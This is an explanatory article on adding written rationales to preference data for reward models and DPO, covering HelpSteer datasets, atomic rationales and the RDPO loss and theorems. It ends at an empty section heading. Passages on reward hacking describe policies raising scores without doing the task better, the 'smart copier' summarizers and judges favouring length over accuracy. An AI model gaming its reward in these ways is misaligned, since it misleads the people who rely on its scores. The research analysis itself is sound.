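# Rationales attached to preference comparisons in language model reward training

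## What is a preference comparison, and what can a written reason add to it?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its first round of training, on a very large body of text, makes it good at continuing documents but not necessarily at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further, and much of that training relies on comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses, then labels the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair.

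A preference label records only which response the annotator chose. The annotator may have chosen it because it was true, short or polite, and the training data would look the same in each case. A rationale is a text that explains why one response is better. Both people and language models can write rationales, and researchers have tried several ways of training on them. They hope that models will learn from fewer pairs and stop treating length as a sign of quality, but worry that models will learn to write convincing reasons without judging any better.

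### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward training can ask people to compare texts instead of scoring them because people struggle to give consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in early work at OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Their labelers picked the best of four texts. Even this was hard, and the researchers themselves agreed with one another on only about 60% of these choices, where guessing would give 25%.

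Most later work follows a recipe called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward for it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses gives six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, they used its scores as the reward for training the language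 model, which is called the policy at this stage.

Labelers do not have to explain their preferences in this process. Ouyang and colleagues did have labelers fill in a form when assessing finished outputs, with boxes for problems such as ignoring the instruction, making up facts or giving harmful advice. But the reward model's loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimize) uses only the ranking.

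That loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score that the reward model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write $y_w$ for the response the annotator preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ for the other. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

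$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model scores one response 2 and the other 0, the difference is 2, and the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response is 0.88. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If the annotator preferred the other response, the loss is 2.13 and training makes a larger change, raising the low score and reducing the high one. Scores of 12 and 10 would give the same results because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, only the difference matters. A single score therefore doesn't measure how good a response is.

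The InstructGPT reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

The annotator can be a person or a language model. Human labels are expensive, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces a line of work in which a language model supplies some or all of the preferences. Reward models also differ in their output. A scalar reward model gives a single score. InstructGPT's researchers made one by removing the last layer of a language model and having it output a score. A generative reward model reads the prompt and the responses and writes its verdict as text, usually after giving some reasons.

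Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt of this kind, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the model to compare two responses, explain the comparison briefly, and then end with a letter for the winner or for a tie. It also tells the model to ignore the order and length of the responses, presumably because these can affect the verdict. Developers can prompt an ordinary language model in this way or train one specially for the job. Zhong and colleagues note that some developers who need a number use the probability the model gives to the token (the word or piece of a word) that states the verdict.

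### From preferences to a policy

With a reward model in hand, developers let the policy write responses, score them, and adjust the policy toward whatever scored well. Left to itself this goes wrong, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training pairs. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

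Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, and the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better.

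Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can drop the separate reward model altogether. The objective above has a known best solution: multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes a function of the policy, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

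$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ is the preferred response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference, so it rises above 1 as training makes that response more likely. The ratio $\rho(y_l)$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The minus sign between them makes the loss fall whenever the preferred response gains on the rejected one. The factor $\beta$ sets how much a given gain counts. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift is enough to make the loss low, so the policy stays close to the reference. The outer $-\log\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry loss again.

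At the start of training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.14 and the loss drops to 0.63. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order produce larger updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

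*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers now use to train both policies and reward models that generate text. For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs (64 in that work), and each output gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Outputs with a positive result become more likely, and outputs with a negative result become less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, needs an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The reward can come from a reward model or from a simple check, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which gives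 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two outputs out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards provide nothing to learn from.

### One label, several explanations

All these methods start from the same bare label, which marks one response as better without giving a reason. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. One response correctly presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, a system's being in two states at once. Another wrongly names quantum entanglement, a link between two particles, and adds a closing remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is. If an annotator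 marks the first response as better, the label alone doesn't show a reward model whether the reason was the correct concept or the absence of the closing remark.

Ideally, the reward model would learn from this comparison to prefer accurate physics. But the preferred response is also shorter, and plainer in tone because it leaves out the closing remark. "Prefer the accurate one", "prefer the short one" and "prefer the plain one" all predict the label perfectly. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot separate these rules, because any rule that scores the preferred response above the other will do. The length rule is also much easier to learn than the accuracy rule, since it requires only counting words rather than knowing physics.

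In most collections of preference pairs, the two responses differ in many ways at once, and those differences are correlated. A careful answer, for example, tends to be longer than a careless one. More pairs help only if they break this correlation. If annotators chose the longer response in 70 pairs out of 100, a reward model that only counted words would agree with the labels 70% of the time. That is not far below the accuracy of the InstructGPT reward models, and the accuracy figure alone would not show that the model was only counting words.

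Liu and colleagues scored their example with a publicly available reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct response scored 4.48, and the longer, wrong response scored 4.66. If these are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the correct response had a 46% chance of being the better one. A version of the correct response with only one word changed, "entanglement" in place of "superposition", scored 4.47. The error therefore lowered the score by 0.01, while the closing remark raised it by 0.19.

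Liu and colleagues picked that example to make a point, but their wider results support it. Skywork-Reward, among the best reward models of 2024, had an accuracy of about 70% on their whole benchmark. On the comparisons where the wrong response had the more elaborate style, its accuracy was 46.6%, which is worse than guessing at random.

Policies can go wrong in the same way. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarize articles, and got what they called "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copying sentences is an easy way to be accurate, and some labelers used it as a quick check for accuracy. The labels were therefore about equally consistent with a preference for accuracy and a preference for copying. Labelers preferred the model's summaries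 to ones people had written. If a few labelers had written "accurate, but it only copies the article", the researchers might have noticed a pattern that is very hard to see in 60,000 choices without reasons.

The reason "Entanglement is the wrong concept" rules out length and tone as explanations of the label on the cat pair. It does so with one pair, where bare labels might need hundreds, and this is the basic case for rationales. But it works only if the stated reason is the real one. An annotator who simply liked the shorter response may write about physics because it sounds better. A language model asked to justify a label can usually do so fluently, and it can often justify the opposite label too.

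### Where a rationale enters training

Having the reason is one thing and getting it into a loss function is another. Researchers have done it in three ways.

One way to use rationales is to train the policy to write them, although users of the finished model never see one. Each training example contains the prompt, both responses and the label, and the policy learns to predict the rationale token by token, as in pretraining. It learns from the preference at the same time, for instance through a version of the DPO loss with an added term for the rationale. The idea is that a model must represent how the two responses differ to predict a rationale such as "entanglement is the wrong concept", and that what it learns will carry over to its own answers.

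Another way to use written reasons is to have the reward model write them before its verdict, which requires a generative reward model. Each token it writes depends on the tokens before it, so once it has written that response B confuses two concepts, a verdict for B becomes less likely. Developers can train it to imitate rationales that people or stronger models wrote. Or they can use outcome-only training, in which they sample a group of outputs, each with its reasons and verdict, reward those whose verdict matches the label, and update the model with GRPO.

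Outcome-only training needs no rationales, but it can reward bad reasoning. The basic form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives every token of an output the same credit, so a bad argument that happens to end in the right verdict gains as much as a good one. A wrong argument seldom produces the right number in mathematics, but it will produce the right verdict between two responses about half the time.

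The remaining way is to grade the reward model's reasons against the human rationales. The model lists its reasons, and its rationale consistency is the share of the annotators' reasons that a grader finds in that list. Suppose a reward model picks the correct response about the cat because it is "clear and to the point", while the annotator's only reason was the mix-up of concepts. On this pair, the model has perfect outcome accuracy, the share of pairs on which its verdict matches the label, but its rationale consistency is zero. Developers can use this grade only to measure a model, or they can add it to the reward and train on it. In both cases, someone has to collect the human reasons, and a person or a model has to decide when two differently worded reasons mean the same thing.

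The most important distinction between experiments is whether the content of the reasons affects training. If it does, the method is a form of rationale supervision. A generative reward model trained only on outcomes may write long reasons without having received any rationale supervision.

### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in experiments on rationales, and they differ in how the right answer is determined. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses to chat, safety and reasoning prompts. People verified which response is better, often by a checkable flaw such as a bug or a false fact. RM-Bench measures whether a reward model still identifies the correct response when the two differ only subtly or when the wrong one is longer or better formatted. Human annotators checked the chat responses,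 while the code and mathematics responses are checked with unit tests (small programs that run the code) and known solutions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model can tell a right answer from a subtly wrong one on 350 hard questions, using labels from the answer keys and automatic checkers of existing datasets. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), measures policies rather than reward models. A language model judge compares a policy's responses to 500 difficult user prompts with those of a baseline model, and the judge's preference is used in place of a correct answer.

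Scores do not carry over from one benchmark to another. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. The score expected from random guessing can also differ. Tan and colleagues show a generative judge each pair twice, once in each order, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A scalar reward model would get 50% by chance, because it scores each response separately and the order does not affect it.

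RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench score only the verdict, so a reward model that picks the right response about the cat because it is short gets full marks. Arena-Hard has a different limitation. Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and those from human votes on the website Chatbot Arena, but its judge is itself a generative reward model. A policy trained against a similar model may do well on Arena-Hard because it has learned what such judges rate highly.

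## How are human-written reasons collected, and what do they contain?

Open preference datasets contained almost no human-written reasons until October 2024. The closest earlier example came from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries, and OpenAI released 64,832 such comparisons, all on Reddit posts. Each record has a field for a note on each summary. According to OpenAI's guide to the data, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), workers wrote these notes before reading the post, to record how they understood the summary, although they could edit them later. In the guide's example, which concerns a post about a car accident, the worker asks in one note whether driving fast caused it and writes in the other, "Unclear what happened." The worker then picked one of the summaries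 with a confidence of 8, but neither note explains the choice. The reward model learned to predict the preferred summary, not the notes.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists the other main datasets of those years. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has more than 160,000 pairs, each with a choice. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, has ratings for qualities such as humor and creativity. UltraFeedback does attach a reason of two or three sentences to every rating, but GPT-4 wrote both the ratings and the reasons. Other researchers turned UltraFeedback into preference pairs, using average ratings to pick the winners.

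The HelpSteer2-Preference team at NVIDIA believed theirs was the first open, general-topic dataset to include human-written reasons for preferences. They wanted the reasons mainly to make the data easier to interpret, though they also tried training reward models on them.

### From seven options to 7,118 pairs

NVIDIA hired its annotators through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Each annotator saw a prompt with two responses and first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then compared the two by choosing one of seven options and writing a free-text justification. Six of the options ran from "much better" for the first response (scored −3) to "much better" for the second (+3). The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice.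 The seventh option was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

Three to five annotators did this independently for each pair. To get one label, the researchers averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded the result. If those three spanned more than two points, they discarded the pair. With scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is discarded. This step removed 10% of the pairs and left 9,125. In 22% of these the average rounded to zero, for instance because two annotators slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. The researchers excluded these from training too, leaving 7,118 pairs.

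Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting squares the distance between two scores, so a disagreement of three steps counts nine times as much as one of a single step. On the raw scores kappa was 0.489, which they call moderate. Keeping the closest three scores and dropping the pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping the near-ties raised it to 0.878.

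Much of that rise follows from the procedure, because keeping the three most similar scores out of five increases agreement whether or not the discarded scores were mistakes. The raw figure is a better guide to how well a new annotator would agree with the old ones, since 0.878 describes pairs and scores that the researchers selected for agreement. The training set also leaves out many of the pairs on which careful people disagree, where knowing each person's reasons would help most.

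### Instructions and justifications

NVIDIA's guidelines ranked four criteria: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were told to penalize needless length and to prefer the shorter response if two tied on everything else. The guidelines gave little advice on how to write the justification, beyond asking annotators to call the responses "@Response 1" and "@Response 2".

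They included sample justifications, which vary a good deal in how much they explain. One prompt asks for a list of four ways to increase oxygen emissions, with lower-case letters starting from D as item markers. The justification is that one response used a capital letter and that "@Response 2 has incorrect facts about respiration". A reader can check both complaints against the text, and neither concerns length. Another sample compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis. The reason given is that "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred", and that this response gives additional facts. That may well be an honest account of the choice, but a reward model that learned from it would learn to score formatting and extra material higher, which reasons are meant to prevent.

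Annotators' written justifications average about four sentences and 483 characters, and 97.8% of them mention both responses. Their layout varied because the box was free text. The verdict appears only in the first sentence in 57.6% of them, and in both the first and the last in 27.5%. Another 7.6% contain no verdict. Some of these list strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and some call the responses equal, although the form had no option for a tie.

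To make the texts uniform, the researchers split each one into a verdict and an elaboration. They dropped justifications without a verdict instead of asking a language model to rewrite them, since the model might have made things up. They ended with 24,698 justifications. They also made a smaller set of 6,618, with one per pair, each from an annotator whose choice matched the final label. When they trained a reward model on these texts, they put the elaboration first, so the model learned to give its reasons before its verdict, although most annotators had written the verdict first.

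Wang and colleagues also used Nemotron-4-340B, an NVIDIA language model, to sort the smaller set by topic. It classified 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Only 5.9% discussed what the researchers called stylistic factors, and 1.4% discussed how far a response matched the user's own opinions or way of writing. The researchers took the low figures as a sign that annotators had followed the advice to judge substance.

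That conclusion is too strong. "Stylistic" here means tone, such as whether a response is friendly, funny or persuasive. The same analysis counts length and layout separately, and found that 19.7% of the justifications discuss conciseness and 13.5% discuss structure. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones, since these annotators had just rated both responses for correctness and coherence, and those words were fresh in their minds when they wrote their justifications.

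### More annotators and shorter reasons in HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 40,476 pairs. Nearly half are general chat, and the rest cover code, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and conversations in 13 languages other than English. Scale AI recruited most of the more than 6,400 annotators, who came from 77 countries and regions, and a second company, Translated, recruited those for the multilingual part. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators needed fluency in the language. All were allowed to search the web but not to use language models. Among the general annotators, 57% were in the United States, while among the code annotators 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

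Each annotator wrote three texts per pair. Two were feedback, one for each response, explaining its helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other response. The third gave the reason for the preference in 10 to 50 words. This time the guidelines prohibited first-person remarks, lists and vague statements. They also fixed the opening of the first sentence, as in "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", so no one had to search the text for the preference afterwards.

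The guidelines also tied preferences to ratings by telling annotators to call a response "much better" only if they had rated it at least two points more helpful than the other. The rating, the feedback and the preference reason therefore all express one judgment, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

NVIDIA published the longer texts separately. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used them to train one model that writes feedback on a draft and another that uses the feedback to edit the draft. For each response, they kept the three pieces of feedback whose helpfulness judgments agreed most, because outliers in an early sample had tended to be mistaken. They kept three rather than one because people who give the same overall rating often notice different problems.

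| | HelpSteer2-Preference reasons | HelpSteer3 preference reasons | HelpSteer3 feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text is about | two responses compared | two responses compared | one response by itself |
| Length requested | no set limit | 10–50 words | 50–250 words |
| Average length | 483 characters | 215 characters | 438 characters |
| Size of the dataset | 9,125 pairs | 40,476 pairs | 81,642 responses |

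Shorter reasons cover less. Wang and colleagues counted the preference reasons containing a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing". The share was 49.4% in HelpSteer3 and 67.7% in the older, longer justifications. It was lowest, at 41.9%, in the multilingual part, where reasons average 144 characters. The 67.7% figure needs some care, because the 2024 paper reported 12.9% for the same dataset and word list. The newer figure looks more plausible, since it is close to the 61.4% obtained by using Nemotron to read the texts. Counting words is a crude method in any case. By the newer count, 46.5% of the older justifications concern verbosity, but the word list for verbosity includes "detail" and "thorough", and the share obtained with Nemotron was half that.

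In HelpSteer3, annotators' reasons and choices can also be compared with their instructions. The guidelines said that length should normally have no direct effect on the preference, yet 31.2% of the reasons contain a word about length or detail. Preferred responses are longer on average than rejected ones, by 8.7% in general chat and 19.4% in code. Annotators may still have followed the guidelines, since a complete answer is often longer and those working on code were instructed to check for comments in the program. The reasons are too ambiguous to settle this, because "more thorough" could mean that a response contained a necessary step or that it looked like more work had gone into it.

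### Reasons that annotators did not write

If a user has already chosen between two responses, researchers can ask a language model to guess why. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes doing this for 18,319 comparisons by giving GPT-4o the question, both responses and the user's choice, and asking it for the reason. This worked better than asking the model which response the user would choose. It is also far cheaper than hiring annotators, and it yielded 4,469 distinct preferences. But the user never confirmed the reasons, and as with the cat pair, others might fit the choice equally well.

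*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) takes another approach, recording annotators' reading behavior alongside their preferences and estimating which words drew their attention. In one pair of responses about flavorings for beef patties, the annotator's attention centered on an odd remark in the chosen response that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". Reading data can show that someone noticed a phrase even if they never mention it, but not whether the phrase counted for or against the response, which a written reason could help clarify.

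### Splitting free text into single points

A paragraph of human comments is hard to compare with a paragraph written by a model. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore broke the comments into "atomic rationales", each making one specific point. (This is a different Wang, working with Alibaba's Qwen team.) They took 250 examples from each of HelpSteer3's four domains and gave GPT-5 the conversation, both responses and the annotators' comments, including the separate feedback on each response. GPT-5 returned a list of atomic rationales and a list of what it had left out. The resulting benchmark, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 pairs, with an average of 4.37 rationales per pair.

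The researchers instructed GPT-5 to keep only points about problems or errors, merge duplicates, and drop anything vague or neutral. If two annotators contradicted each other, it dropped the conflicting statements. It could not add its own points, but it could use the surrounding material to make a vague comment more precise, so an item on the final list may be more precise than anything an annotator wrote. The researchers read 93 random cases and judged the lists faithful to the original comments.

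In one of their examples, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. The first response suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have described himself as "mesmerized", and explains that this would have been a metaphor. The second says that the model has no information about a Geoffrey Hurd and that no sources support the story about Howe. Three annotators commented, and GPT-5 reduced their comments to three faults in the first response: it offers no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark, it does not refute the false claim about hypnosis, and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant.

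The second fault is debatable, since the first response does explain that Howe's remark was not a claim to have been hypnotized. The check on the 93 cases would not catch this kind of problem because it compared the lists with the annotators' comments, not with the responses. GPT-5 also discarded a comment that "Geoffrey's actual first name was Douglas", on the grounds that it criticized neither response. Douglas Hurd was a minister under Thatcher, so the comment probably identified the source of the user's confusion.

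The benchmark also leaves out praise, so the human reasons it keeps are all criticisms. If an annotator preferred a story because its ending was moving, that point is kept only if someone also criticized the other story's ending. The researchers then removed pairs with fewer than three points or more than seven, since they had found that very short and very long lists often came from poor feedback. This rule would exclude a pair like the one about Schrödinger's cat, where a single wrong concept determines the preference.

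Wang and colleagues built a second benchmark, CW-Atomic, for creative writing, where much of what makes a text good is hard to define. They took requests for fiction, essays, film reviews, popular science and other writing from online logs, and paired texts by human writers and several language models. Three annotators judged each of 350 pairs, giving an overall verdict and then at least two strengths and two weaknesses for each text, with evidence from the text for each point. Removing the pairs on which annotators disagreed left 207. The loss of 41% of the pairs suggests that tastes differ considerably, and it means that the benchmark covers only cases where the annotators agreed.

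Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then merged the comments and deleted general remarks such as "The writing flows naturally". The published examples keep some praise, unlike HelpSteer3-Atomic. Annotators were told to judge writing quality and completeness, "not factuality", but in one of the two examples, an article about a new way of seeing color, the leading reason is that one text mistook a device called Oz for a professor and cited the wrong journal. That is a reasonable concern for popular science, and it suggests that a reason can record what an annotator valued even when it fell outside the instructions.

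### Cost and label quality

None of these projects reports the price or time per pair. The teams describe their pay as competitive or in line with local costs, and Translated guarantees at least the local minimum wage. The amount of writing gives a rough idea of the effort. In HelpSteer3, each annotator writes about 1,100 characters across two pieces of feedback and one preference reason. With three to five annotators, that is roughly 550 to 900 words per pair, whereas a bare label takes a click. The preference reason is only a fifth of that text, so collecting it alone could cost much less.

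Wang and colleagues at Alibaba write that atomic reasons add no burden for annotators beyond organizing their reasons into specific points with evidence. This seems inconsistent with their guidelines, which require at least eight such points per pair. It also assumes that annotators are already writing reasons. They acknowledge that their method is difficult to scale because it needs high-quality human annotation.

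They also argue that reasons are worth the expense because annotators who have to explain a choice read more carefully, which improves the labels. They cite the HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference papers, but neither paper tested this. Every annotator in both projects had to write a reason, so there was no comparison group without reasons. The NVIDIA team attributed the high agreement in HelpSteer3 to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering of outliers, and did not mention the written reasons.

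The Alibaba team did not test the claim either. A simple test would randomly assign annotators to write a reason or not, give both groups the same pairs, and compare their choices with answers that experts have checked. The claim is plausible, but asking for reasons could also have the opposite effect. Annotators who know they will have to defend a choice in writing may pick the response that is easier to defend. For example, they may choose a dull story over a livelier one with a misplaced capital letter, because the error is easier to point to than the dullness.

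## Can reasons written by a language model make preference optimization need less data?

Reasons written by a language model cost almost nothing, so it is inexpensive to take existing preference pairs, have a model explain each label, and test whether a policy trained on the explanations needs fewer pairs. In 2024, a group of researchers did this with RDPO, which adds one term to the DPO loss. On one dataset, RDPO matched plain DPO's best result with a third of the pairs.

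Small models wrote the explanations, and in most experiments the writer was the same 7-billion-parameter model that was then trained on them. The result is surprising because the policy was learning from text it could have written itself.

### From a joint probability to a loss

DPO models only the probability of the label, while RDPO models the probability of the label and the rationale $r$ together. By the chain rule, the probability of two things is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first:

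$$P(y_w \succ y_l,\, r \mid x) = P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; P(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

DPO already covers the first factor. The second is the probability of the explanation for a reader who has the prompt, both responses and the label. A language model can compute it by taking all of that as context and multiplying the probabilities of the rationale's tokens, and in RDPO the policy itself does this job. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

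$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

The chain rule alone would give $\gamma = 1$. The developers made $\gamma$ adjustable to control how much the rationale counts, and used $\gamma = 2$ in their main experiments.

One could also split the joint probability the other way, with the rationale first and then the label given the rationale. A generative reward model that reasons before its verdict works in that order. RDPO instead trains the policy to explain a choice it has already been given, so the added term doesn't reward it for choosing correctly.

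### How the weight decides what the policy learns

At the start of training, the DPO loss on the pair about Schrödinger's cat is 0.69. If the rationale is 50 tokens long and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, the rationale's negative log-likelihood is 50 × 0.693, or 34.7. With $\gamma = 2$, the rationale adds 69.3 to the loss, a hundred times the DPO part. Training programs often average over tokens instead of summing, in which case the rationale adds only 1.39.

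However, the size of a loss can be misleading, because the gradient is what changes the model. DPO pushes the log-probability of every token up in the preferred response and down in the rejected one, with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. This strength is 0.05 at the start of training. For each rationale token, the strength is $\gamma$ if the rationale loss is summed over tokens and $\gamma/50$ if it is averaged.

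| $\gamma$ | Strength on a rationale token, relative to a response token (sum) | The same (average over 50 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 times | 0.4 times |
| 2 | 40 times | 0.8 times |
| 10 | 200 times | 4 times |

With a sum, then, training is mostly imitation of explanations, with a little preference learning. With an average, the two start out roughly balanced at $\gamma = 2$, but once the policy ranks a pair confidently, say with $z = 3$, the strength on that pair's response tokens has dropped to about 0.005, while the strength on the rationale tokens is unchanged.

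The developers tried six values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, and the results barely changed. The benefit may not depend on careful tuning, but the results would also barely change if the rationale term already dominated the loss at $\gamma = 1$. Common optimizers adjust their step size to the scale of the gradient, so a tenfold increase in a term that makes up nearly all of the loss has little effect. Runs with $\gamma$ at 0.1 or 0.01 would help distinguish these explanations.

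### What the theorem assumes

The developers also gave a theoretical argument for saving data. It concerns generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on its training pairs and its loss on new ones. Write $S$ for the prompt and two responses, $Z$ for the label, $R$ for the rationale and $\theta$ for the trained parameters. With $n$ pairs, and with $s$ measuring how widely the loss varies, the error without rationales is at most

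$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}\,\big[\,I(\theta;Z) + I(\theta;S \mid Z)\,\big]}$$

and with rationales it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}\,\big[\,I(\theta;Z) + \delta + \eta\,\big]}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another. $I(\theta;Z)$ measures how much information the parameters contain about the labels, and the developers expect it to be similar with and without rationales. $I(\theta;S \mid Z)$ measures how much information the parameters contain about the texts beyond the labels. A model that retains a great deal about its training texts has probably learned accidental features, such as the closing remark in the cat pair, and this raises the bound. With rationales, two small constants replace $I(\theta;S \mid Z)$. For a fixed error, the number of pairs needed is proportional to the quantity in the bracket, so if that quantity shrank from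 9 bits to 3, a third of the pairs would give the same guarantee.

The theorem depends on $\eta$ and $\delta$ being small. The constant $\eta$ limits how uncertain the rationale is given the label. But a label is a single bit, and the rationale for the cat pair has to mention quantum concepts while the rationale for a pair about payroll has to mention arithmetic. If each label had 1,000 equally likely rationales, $\eta$ would be about 10 bits. A rationale that only repeats the label, such as "The first response is better," satisfies the condition perfectly but explains nothing. The theorem therefore works best when rationales lack the additional content that was the reason for collecting them.

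The other constant, $\delta$, limits what the parameters retain about the texts beyond the label and the rationale. Assuming that $\delta$ is small comes close to assuming the conclusion. This assumption is also hard to reconcile with DPO, which changes the probabilities of the training responses themselves. The developers prove some supporting lemmas but describe their justification as partial, and say that a full one would require analyzing the particular algorithm.

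The theorem also differs from RDPO in a more basic way. It is about a learner that predicts labels, and the improved version of that learner sees the rationale when it predicts. An RDPO policy predicts rationales from labels during training and has neither when it later answers a question. A better bound on predicting labels from reasons is therefore little evidence of how well such a policy will answer.

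A second theorem measures how much a rationale reveals about the label to someone who has already read the prompt and responses. It treats the rationale as a vote for one response. Suppose the texts alone make one label 70% likely, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. A vote that matches the label 90% of the time supplies 0.46 of those bits, and a vote that always matches supplies all of them. But in RDPO a language model writes the rationale to justify a known label, so the vote should nearly always match, even if the label was random. The loss also already contains the label. A rationale could still add information about which differences between the responses mattered, but the theorem leaves this out by treating the rationale as a vote.

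None of this shows that RDPO can't work, only that the case for it has to come from the experiments.

### Three thousand pairs against nine thousand

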